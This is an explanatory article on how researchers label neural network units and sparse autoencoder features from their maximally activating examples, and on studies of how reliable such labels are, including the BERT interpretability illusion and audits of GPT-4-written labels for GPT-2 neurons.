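# Reliability of maximally activating examples as explanations of neural network features

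## How a unit is labelled from the inputs that activate it most

A maximally activating example for a part of a neural network is an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, on which that part produces one of its highest outputs. Researchers collect a few of these inputs, look for what they share, and name the part after it, such as "dog detector" or "Arabic script feature". Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their answers, have used this method to name parts of image classifiers, language models and medical imaging systems. The inputs are only partial evidence that a name is right.

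### Units, directions and sparse autoencoders

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made of many neurons. Each neuron multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights learned in training, adds up the results, and outputs a single number, its activation for that input. Training doesn't assign a meaning to this number, so people have to work one out afterwards.

Like a neuron, a direction has an activation. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons in a layer, such as 0.8 times one neuron minus 0.3 times another. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that directions, rather than single neurons, are the basic elements of a network. The word "unit" covers both neurons and directions. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use it in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* for any part of a network that turns an input into one number.

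Single neurons are hard to label because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these shared some subtle shape by looking at synthetic images optimised to excite the neuron, but the images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites 2020 work by Geva and colleagues in which neurons in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

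The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, so the directions have to share neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) presents superposition as one possible cause. Sharing neurons causes few problems when the features rarely occur together, as with Korean text and web requests.

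Bricken and colleagues found a second reason a neuron can come to have several meanings, which applies even without superposition. For example, a model might have a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts A, B, C and D that never overlap, each followed by its own next word. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model predicts perfectly in A and guesses among three words in the other contexts, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.8. If it switches on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training favours the neuron with two meanings because it gives the lower loss.

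A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second network that takes a layer's activations x and rewrites them as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is that feature's activation. Training penalises both the error in rebuilding x and the total size of the feature activations. The second penalty pushes nearly all the activations to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model and focused on a version with 4,096 features. The features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons, but they are also identified only by number, so someone still has to work out what feature 3450, for example, represents.

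### From dataset to label

Labelling a unit usually starts with a probing dataset, often the network's own validation images or training text. The researcher runs the whole dataset through the network and records the unit's activations. Most networks produce many values per input, because a language model computes an activation for every token (a word or piece of a word) and an image network computes one for every patch of a grid. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, the grid is 13 by 13, so each unit has 169 values per image.

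To rank inputs, the researcher has to reduce the unit's activations across each input to one value, generally the maximum or the mean. This choice can change the ranking. Suppose a unit outputs 9 on one patch of the first photograph and zero on the other 168, and 3 on every patch of the second. The first photograph ranks higher by the maximum (9 to 3), but the second ranks higher by the mean (3 to about 0.05). A unit for small objects would look more sensible when inputs are ranked by the maximum, and a unit for overall texture when they are ranked by the mean.

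Researchers then sort the inputs by activation, commonly keep the top 5 to 20, though some keep more, and mark the region of each that drove the activation. This is easy in text, where each token can be shaded by its activation, but takes more work in images. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, made about 5,000 copies of each top image, covered a different 11-by-11-pixel square in each copy, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. The squares that made a large difference mark the region that matters. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran the network's operations in reverse to project an activation back onto the pixels. The top image patches for one unit seemed to have little in common until the projection showed that the unit responded to the grass in the background, not the objects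 in front of it. Without the projection, an observer would have mislabelled the unit or given up on labelling it.

The last step is to write the label, a word or short phrase for whatever the marked regions share.

This method labels a unit from a very small fraction of the data. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, showed nine image patches per unit from a validation set of 50,000 images, or 0.018%. Opinion polls can rely on even smaller fractions because they draw respondents at random. But these patches are selected for producing the highest activation, which is the quantity the label has to explain, so they can't be used to calculate a margin of error for the rest of the images.

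### Who writes the label

Zeiler and Fergus mostly used their pictures to understand and improve networks. After inspecting the first two layers of an existing design, they shrank its first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7, and accuracy rose. A year later, Zhou and colleagues had units named systematically by paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers saw the active regions of the 60 top images for a unit and typed whatever theme they saw. They then marked the images that did not fit. To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers added three images with strongly negative activations, which workers had to reject before they could submit. In around 60% of units per layer, more than 75% of the images fitted the theme. The network had learned only to classify scenes such as bedrooms and streets, yet workers gave many of its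 units the names of objects.

Labelling units by hand is slow, and two people may choose different words for the same thing. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead used a fixed list of 1,197 visual concepts and a set of images in which annotators had marked where each concept appears, mostly pixel by pixel. For every unit, they took the locations in the top 0.5% of its activations and measured their overlap with each concept's marked regions. They used intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04, and it was labelled with the concept that had the highest IoU.

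That threshold is generous. If the two regions are equal in size, an IoU of 0.04 means that only about 8% of each lies inside the other, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the figure as surprisingly low and unexplained. Bau and colleagues asked human raters whether each label described most of a unit's 15 top image patches. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, among units that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, largely because the list had too few words for simple colours and textures, and the method can only choose labels from the list. Even when a listed concept matches, a person may see something different. For one unit the method chose "crosswalk" where a human annotator had written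 "horizontal lines". Both labels fit the top images, but only the second would lead someone to expect the unit to activate on a photograph of window blinds.

Since 2023, language models have usually written the labels. The model reads a unit's top text examples and summarises the pattern, which removes the fixed list and most of the human labour. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a prominent approach to explaining SAE features. The SAEs in its main experiments have about 262,000 features each, far more than anyone will label by hand. The labels end up in public databases such as Neuronpedia, where anyone can look up a feature's explanation. Meng and colleagues wanted to use Neuronpedia's labels as training data but found that they "vary substantially in reliability", so they first had another language model filter them. It checked whether the top examples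 shared a coherent pattern, whether the explanation was specific, and whether the examples consistently supported it. All these checks rely on the top examples, so a label could pass and still be wrong about how the feature responds to other inputs.

### Recall, precision and cause

The label "dog unit" in a database can mean at least three things. It may mean that the inputs that activate the unit show dogs. The label's recall is the share of activating inputs that it fits. It may also mean that dogs activate the unit, and the label's precision is the share of dog pictures that do so. Or it may mean that the network uses the unit to process pictures of dogs, which is a causal claim.

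Oikarinen and colleagues use six pictures (a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) to show how recall and precision can differ. A unit for pets is active on the first three and inactive on the rest.

| Label | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

Of the labels "animal", "pet" and "dog", only "pet" has both high recall and high precision. Recall alone cannot distinguish it from "animal", because every picture that activates the unit shows an animal, and precision alone cannot distinguish it from "dog".

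Different authors use "precision" and "recall" for different quantities. Zhou and colleagues define a unit's precision as the share of its top images that fit the theme, which is recall in the sense used here. Bricken and colleagues call recall "specificity" and precision "sensitivity".

Oikarinen and colleagues demonstrate that raters who judge whether a label fits a unit's top images measure only recall, the share of the unit's activating inputs that fit the label. Even this overstates what they measure, because they see only the inputs that activate the unit most. Suppose a unit is active on 2,500 of 50,000 images and its top ten all show dogs. The recall of the label "dog" could be anywhere from 0.4%, if none of the other 2,490 shows a dog, to 100%. If the dataset contains 3,000 dog images, at least ten of them activate the unit, but its response to the other 2,990 is unknown. Raters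 also can't tell from the ten images whether the unit responds to dogs or to something that happens to accompany dogs in all ten. This problem becomes serious in medical images, where a chest drain may accompany the disease.

The SAE feature that Bricken and colleagues named after Arabic script shows how much lower activations can differ from the top ones. When its activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script, compared with 25% when it was barely active. Over all activating tokens the figure was 81%, which is high given that Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the data, but anyone who saw only the top examples would have put it near 100%. In a random selection of texts, the feature also did not activate on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where another Arabic feature was active. Top examples can also completely hide a unit's response to a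 type of input. Bricken and colleagues searched the model's 512 neurons for any with Arabic script among their 20 top examples and found one neuron, with one such example.

Labels based on the top images have been less reliable for other units. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of a unit's selectivity on 721,536 images that AlexNet had classified correctly. One measure, the share of a unit's 60 top images that belong to one class, gave misleadingly high estimates of selectivity. Over the whole set, the most selective units missed many images of their supposed object, responded to many images of other things, or did both.

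A unit may carry information that the rest of the network ignores. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) distinguish between a concept that a model encodes and one that it uses. Testing whether the model uses a concept requires changing the unit's activation and observing the effect. For a supposed year neuron, they give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with the value it takes for some other year, and check whether the answer changes to match. Bricken and colleagues used a simpler intervention, setting the Arabic feature to zero, and the model got worse at predicting Arabic text.

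Evidence of this kind sometimes supports the labels. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that, in a scene-classification network, units that were important for recognising more kinds of scene also matched their concepts more closely. This is a tendency across hundreds of units, so it does not show whether any particular unit does what its label suggests.

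### What the method is good for

Given all this, it may seem odd that anyone starts with top examples. The main reason is cost. One pass over the dataset records the activations of every unit in a layer together, and after that a label takes only a glance or a single request to a language model. (For SAEs the bill is larger, as Meng and colleagues point out, because each new SAE needs its own pass over a large body of text and its own set of summaries.)

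Labelling a unit from its top examples also requires no predefined list of concepts, so it can reveal features that nobody thought to look for. Olah and colleagues describe units in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other, apparently to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. They had not expected such units, and a list of everyday nouns probably wouldn't have included them.

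The method is somewhat unreliable but still useful, especially as a source of hypotheses. Huang and colleagues, who are among its sharper critics, grant that machine-written labels can help people explore ideas about what a model computes, provided they know how often the labels are wrong before basing decisions on them. Careful users then test these ideas. When Olah and colleagues argued that certain units detect curves, top images from the dataset were one of seven lines of evidence. They also drew artificial curves at different angles, rotated photographs until one unit stopped activating and its neighbour started, and examined the weights connecting the units to the layers before and after. Finally, they built a curve detector by setting its weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

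## BERT neuron 221: one neuron, three apparent meanings

A unit's top examples come from whichever probing dataset the researcher searched. If the label describes the unit accurately, searching a different dataset should lead to roughly the same label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and found that many labels changed when they searched a different dataset.

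Their main example is neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. They searched three sources for the sentences that activated it most, using the same model each time. The top sentences from Quora were questions about what songs mean, including "Angel" by Eric Clapton and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. The top sentences from Wikipedia reported events on a stated date, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. One of them was about the band Queen, but it concerned a record contract rather than a song's meaning. The top sentences from novels described people handling objects, such as pulling a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

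### The test on four text collections

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through the standard BERT-base model with no further training. They used 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, 203,736 from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 from online novels. BERT puts a special marker in front of every input, and its final layer outputs 768 numbers at that marker. The researchers used these numbers as the sentence's embedding, which represents the whole sentence, and treated each number as a neuron's activation.

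The researchers collected the ten sentences that most activated each of several randomly chosen neurons. They did the same for random directions, which give each of the 768 neurons a random weight. They also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for anything the sentences in each set shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random.

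| Ten sentences shown | Number | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Patterns were also stronger in top sentences than in random ones. When annotators found a pattern, it covered an average of 6.8 of a neuron's top ten sentences, compared with 5.1 of the ten sentences in a random set. But a neuron's pattern often changed from one collection to another, and each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

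The paper describes its sample as 25 neurons, but the counts for the separate collections also add up to 25, so each unit counted is probably a set of ten sentences, and some neurons may appear more than once. If the sets are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 61% to 91% for the 80% figure and about 6% to 31% for the 14% figure. The gap between top sentences and random sentences is therefore hard to attribute to chance, but a modest difference between neurons and random directions could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

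### What the random directions show

The top sentences for random directions shared a theme as often as those for neurons, and the theme covered just as many of the ten sentences (6.9 on average). Training adjusts the weights into and out of a neuron, which is a reason to expect the neuron to do some job, but no such reason applies to a direction that the researchers made up afterwards. Labelling the 33 sets of sentences for random directions would have produced 27 believable labels for directions that the model may not use at all. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore not evidence that the model uses the direction.

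BERT may still have meaningful directions. If superposition is right, they rarely coincide with single neurons, so a neuron would be nearly as arbitrary a choice as a random direction. The experiment's results are consistent with both this explanation and the possibility that the themes come entirely from the data.

Random directions are still a useful control for any labelling method. If random directions get clear labels as often as real units do, say 80% of the time, we can't learn anything about the units from how clear their labels are. Researchers have since found clear-looking features even in sparse autoencoders trained on untrained networks, so the problem extends beyond neurons.

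### How one direction picks out several topics

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect to three causes: each dataset covers a narrow range of sentences, BERT places similar sentences close together, and annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

A made-up example shows how narrow datasets and clustering combine. Suppose each embedding had two numbers instead of 768, and the sentences on each topic formed a tight cluster. The neuron's activation is the first number, and the activation along the random direction is −0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second.

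| Topic | Collection | Position | Neuron | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song meanings | Questions | (3, 4) | 3 | 1.4 |
| Cooking | Questions | (1, 5) | 1 | 3.4 |
| Dated events | Encyclopedia | (3, −4) | 3 | −5.0 |
| Village statistics | Encyclopedia | (1, −5) | 1 | −4.6 |

The neuron's top sentences are about songs in one collection and dated events in the other. These clusters are 8 units apart and share only their first number. The random direction gives "cooking" and "village statistics", which look equally convincing. Along any direction, some cluster lies furthest out, and its sentences share a theme because they are neighbours.

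The real embeddings have some of this structure. Given a sentence's embedding, a simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which of the four collections the sentence came from. To test for clustering, the researchers compared the distances among a unit's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours, and scored the overlap from 0 to 1. Sets with a pattern averaged 0.026 and sets without one averaged 0.010. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), although it was not significant at the usual 5% level in either of the Wikipedia-based collections. The researchers conclude that the patterns come primarily from clustering. "Primarily" seems too strong when both scores are so close to zero, but clustering appears to contribute.

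Merging the collections into one dataset might not help. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the remaining comparisons, every top sentence from one collection had a higher activation than every top sentence from the other. A search of the merged dataset would then return only sentences from the collection with the higher activations, and the researcher would miss the pattern in the other.

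A few unusual sentences also appear among the top examples for many neurons. A question about a word in a Dr. Dre song was among the top ten Quora sentences for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest made up 48% of all top-ten places. "Song meanings" may therefore reflect where odd Quora questions sit in the space more than anything particular to neuron 221. Outliers can't fully explain the effect, though, because it persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% and then 10% of sentences.

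As for annotator error, one of the six annotators recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets. At least one annotator saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model might represent a concept. A global concept becomes steadily more common as you move along some direction from any starting point. A dataset-level concept does this only within the region one dataset occupies. A local concept is a cluster with no direction of its own, like the song questions in the example above. A label that names no dataset, such as "song neuron", is justified only for a global concept.

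To look for global concepts, the researchers took 915 tokens that were common in all four collections. They split the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether each token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. About 1.7% of neuron-token pairs would pass this test by chance, because only 2 of the 120 possible orderings of five groups rise or fall steadily. Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of pairs passed, so the neurons' activations are related to how often certain tokens appear.

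Only 1.6% of pairs moved in the same direction in all four collections. That is well above the roughly 0.06% expected if the results in each collection were unrelated, so some global directions probably exist, but they're much rarer than a search of one collection would suggest. The tokens involved most often included "can", "is" and "are", which an annotator reading ten questions about songs would be unlikely to write down.

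### How far the BERT result reaches

The study covers a few dozen sets of sentences from one model that is now eight years old. It covers two earlier layers only informally and leaves other models and images to future work. Using sentence embeddings may also have made the problem worse, because a sentence has a topic, a length, a grammatical form and a tone, so any ten may share something by accident. Most later work on language models uses activations for single tokens, which leaves less room for this.

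Oikarinen and colleagues accept that the choice of probing dataset matters but say another cause is that Bolukbasi and colleagues tested only recall, not precision. Checking precision would catch many bad labels, but not all of them if the check used the same dataset. If the neuron in the example above counts as active when its output exceeds 2, the label "song meanings" has perfect recall and precision among the questions but zero recall in the encyclopedia.

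In a follow-up on BERT, *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) asked whether real text can show what a neuron responds to at all. For each of 924 neurons across all 12 layers, they found the word in BERT's vocabulary that activated it most, then used optimisation to build an artificial input that activated it as strongly as possible. The average activation was 1.3 for the best word and 42.5 for the artificial input, so words reached only about 3% of the artificial input's activation. The researchers therefore argue that naming a neuron after its most activating word is unfaithful.

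This is less damaging than it sounds, because the artificial inputs lie in a part of the input space that real words don't occupy. BERT would not receive them in normal use, so a label that was accurate for all real text would be good enough for most purposes. The experiments on groups of neurons are more informative. An input came close to the embedding of a real word only when it was optimised for 250 to 450 neurons at once, which suggests that single neurons are too small a unit to represent the meaning of a word.

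### Do SAE features keep their labels?

SAE features may do better than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024, compared 100 random SAE features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. The neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. But the study didn't relabel the features on a second dataset. As *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out, researchers still interpret an SAE feature through a set of examples, so a different set could produce a different label.

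The most direct test so far is by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They took SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and had a third model label the same features separately on four collections: the Pile (the mixed text used to train the SAEs), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia, and computer code. Each label came from up to ten top passages. They give four examples, with the labels shortened here:

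| Feature | Pile | C4 | Wikipedia | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7223 (Pythia) | bacterial species | diseases, viruses, bacteria | diseases and infections | computer viruses |
| 3070 (Pythia) | products and services | promotional text | disclosures or directives | assembly-language comments |
| 4081 (Apertus) | titles and headings | end of a phrase | passive voice with "by" | assembly-language comments |
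| 63699 (Apertus) | headings and titles | physical properties | attributed statements | assembly-language code |

Feature 7223 keeps a recognisable meaning throughout, and the switch to computer viruses suggests a broader concept of infection. The other three seem to change meaning between collections, much like neuron 221. All three also appeared to mean "assembly language" on the code collection, possibly because a few unusual inputs rank highly for many units, as with the Dr. Dre question.

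Four hand-picked examples can't show how common this is, and the average similarity between labels doesn't settle the question either. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this similarity using text embeddings, where 1 means identical. Labels for the same feature on different collections averaged 0.84 for Pythia and 0.82 for Apertus, compared with 0.89 and 0.88 when they only redrew the examples from one collection. Changing the collection therefore changed the labels more than redrawing did. But a score of 0.82 doesn't show that labels agree, because the four labels of feature 4081 scored 0.81 despite having no obvious concept in common.

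Of 258 Pythia features that were active on the Pile sample, only 190 were active on all four samples, so the other 68 could not be labelled on every collection. The samples had only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens each, and a larger search would probably find examples for some of these features.

The researchers also tested whether features with good labels on one collection had good labels on another. They used detection scores, which measure how well a judge who sees only the label can pick out activating passages. Stable differences between features accounted for 15% of the variation in scores across collections for Pythia and 41% for Apertus. The scores themselves are very noisy, since the figures were 18% and 7% when the researchers only redrew the examples from one collection, so changes in meaning don't explain all of this instability.

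Writing new text is another way to change the dataset. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, the public database of labels, associated with web development instructions. Texts written to match that label did not activate the feature, which responded instead to Dart, a programming language. Another feature had the label "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *SAEExplainer* presents both cases to promote a new labelling method, so they show that such errors occur in published labels but not how often.

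There are successes too. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined a feature in the language model Llama 3.1-8B that seemed to track hallucination, meaning claims in an answer that the source documents do not support. Its top examples in the SAE's own training text fitted the same description. Given only the label, GPT-5 predicted the feature's activation on 24 held-out answers with a correlation of 0.67. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one feature, and the held-out answers came from the collection used to produce the label.

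Other studies provide indirect evidence about labels by testing whether features remain useful on new data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered from a given text. The best ones were right about 80% of the time on the dataset used to find them, but few did well on other datasets, so "answerability feature" would have been a dataset-level label for most of them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), classifiers built from SAE features also performed poorly on shifted data. The researchers asked a language model to identify features whose labels looked irrelevant to the task. Removing those features improved the classifier on two of the datasets, so the labels carried some information about which features would transfer.

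Results for images are more positive. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained classifiers on SAE features from ordinary photographs and reports that the features generalised to shifted data such as pencil sketches and artistic renditions. But a classifier can combine many features and give the right answer even if some of their labels are wrong.

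Dataset choice also matters before labeling, when researchers train the SAE. According to *FaithfulSAE* (2025), an SAE trained on text unlike the model's own training data often picks up quirks of that text instead of patterns in the model. Testing a feature's label on several probing datasets might reveal this problem, but it would not repair the SAE. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets for all interpretability work. Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report at least the name, size and subject matter of the dataset they searched.

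## GPT-2 neurons labelled and scored by a language model

Bolukbasi and colleagues relied on human annotators, who annotated a few dozen sets of sentences. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons, far too many to label by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) therefore used GPT-4 to label them. They also used a language model to give each label a score, which seemed to show how far to trust it.

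### Label, predict, compare

GPT-4 reads text excerpts that strongly activate a GPT-2 neuron. According to EleutherAI, a research group that later built on the method, each excerpt is a list with one token per line and the neuron's activation beside it. GPT-4 then writes a short label for what the active tokens have in common.

The next step is simulation, in which a model that is given the label but not the activations predicts the neuron's activation at every token in a set of excerpts. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations, calculated over the pooled tokens from all the excerpts. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relationship.

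Here is an invented example for a neuron with the label "days of the week":

| Token | We | meet | on | Monday | or | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The real activations average 2 and the predictions average 3. Multiplying each token's two deviations from these averages and adding the products gives 54. The squared deviations add up to 48 for the real activations and 108 for the predictions, so the score is 54/√(48 × 108) = 54/72 = 0.75. The score is lower because the prediction for "Tuesday" was far too high and because the neuron responded slightly to "on", which the label gave no reason to expect. Predictions of 3 instead of 9 for both weekdays would also score 0.75, since the score doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions.

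### Few labels scored well

OpenAI reports in its summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. Huang and colleagues put the number above 0.8 at about 1,700, or 0.6% of all the neurons. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found an average score of 0.160 in a sample of 400 neurons from the same release.

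Some of these low scores may be due more to the neurons than to the labeller, because a short phrase can't fully describe a polysemantic neuron and a neuron might respond to a concept that people have no word for. But more capable models also wrote higher-scoring labels, GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people, and scores improved when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its label after seeing the neuron's activations on them. OpenAI also concedes that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

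Even a perfect score would not show how the neuron affects the rest of the network, because the method only relates activations to the input text. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and the label "full stops" would fit both.

### Top excerpts and random excerpts

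Bills and colleagues scored each GPT-2 neuron's label on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. They also used a random-only score, which leaves out the top excerpts. The two scores can be very different for the same label.

Suppose a neuron responds strongly to "Monday" and to no other weekday, but its label is "days of the week". The label is scored on five top excerpts and five random ones, each 20 tokens long. Each top excerpt contains one "Monday", with an activation of 10. One random excerpt contains "Thursday", with a predicted activation of 10 and a real activation of 0. Another contains an unrelated word, with a predicted activation of 0 and a real activation of 1. If the predictions are correct for every other token, the label scores 0.91 on all ten excerpts and −0.01 on the five random ones.

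The first score is high because a few large activations dominate the correlation, and the label accounts for those. The second score shows that the label was not useful for predicting activations on ordinary text. But five random excerpts are a poor sample for a neuron that rarely activates. Without the one activation in those excerpts, the correlation would be undefined because all the real values would be zero.

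*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) describes the same trade-off. A small random sample may contain no tokens with high activations, real or predicted. Adding top excerpts supplies tokens with high real activations, but then predictions that are too low lower the score more than predictions that are too high, so overly broad labels tend to pass. Bills and colleagues saw this in their results, and their list of contributions credits Leo Gao with noticing it first. Oikarinen and colleagues later listed top-and-random sampling among the common evaluation practices that fail basic sanity checks.

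Chen measured how well a predictor could score just by separating the top excerpts from the random ones. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top excerpts first. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five and 0 everywhere else, without reading the text or the label, scored an average of 0.227 on the 400 neurons. GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160, and the rule scored higher on 287 neurons. GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used this rule. But a predictor could outscore GPT-4 without identifying which word in an excerpt matters.

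Chen separates the two kinds of success with an identity:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r is the simulation score, r_w is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each excerpt's average from both, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' real and predicted averages. η² is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that gives every word in an excerpt the same value has r_w = 0 and η̂ = 1, so it can score at most η, which averaged 0.288 on these neurons. GPT-4's predictions had an average r_w of 0.143, so the labels carried a little information about individual words.

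### An audit of the highest-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues tested the highest-scoring labels, drawing 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron activated on it. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them. They checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid.

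The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. So a neuron failed to activate on about a third of the phrases that its label covered, and the label missed half of what did activate it. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. Some of the errors look odd beside the labels:

| Label | Fits, and the neuron activated | Fits, but it did not activate | Does not fit, but it activated |
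|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | In a sentence about Philadelphia |
| Four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | In a sentence about revamping a website |
| The word "most" and comparisons | "most people" | "the most talented artist" | In a sentence about hostility |

Among these 300 neurons, labels with higher simulation scores were not more accurate; the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1. All the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that would weaken any correlation, but users who filter by score are choosing from this same range.

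Huang and colleagues explain how a label can score so well and still be wrong half the time. A neuron that activates only on "2000" might be labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". If the test covers both years equally, the label's precision is 0.5. The simulation score will reveal the error only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the label can get a perfect score.

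The audit is strict in some ways. It counts any activation above zero, so weak activations on unrelated words count fully against recall. OpenAI claimed only that a label scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. The audit's precision test also gives rare and common phrases equal weight. Still, someone who finds a neuron labelled "days of the week" will expect it to respond to "Thursday".

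Vague wording makes the labels harder to test. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", and others are worded like "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to 1975.

The second half of the audit tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons as their labels suggest. Huang and colleagues chose four concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) that cover about 80,000 of the labels. They wrote prompts that the model could complete only by using the concept, such as converting 2 miles into kilometres or naming the capital of Canada. They then swapped values as they had for the year neuron, but for a group of neurons at a time. Copying the group's values from a prompt about France into the one about Canada should change the answer from Ottawa to Paris.

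They selected neurons within a layer in three ways: by the score of a matching label, at random, and by measuring how closely each neuron's activation followed words for the concept. On most tasks, the neurons selected by label had about as much effect as the random ones. Selecting by label worked better than random selection when the labels were about numbers, but still far worse than direct measurement. The measured group shows that neurons with an effect existed and that selecting by label missed them. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect.

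Some of the failure probably comes from explaining neurons one at a time. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer as expected, and even 20% of a layer is hundreds of neurons. A single neuron might have too little influence to affect the output, even if its label is perfectly accurate.

### From predicting activations to classifying passages

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, applied the approach to SAE features and changed both the examples given to the labeller and how the labels were tested. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a label for each feature from 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each.

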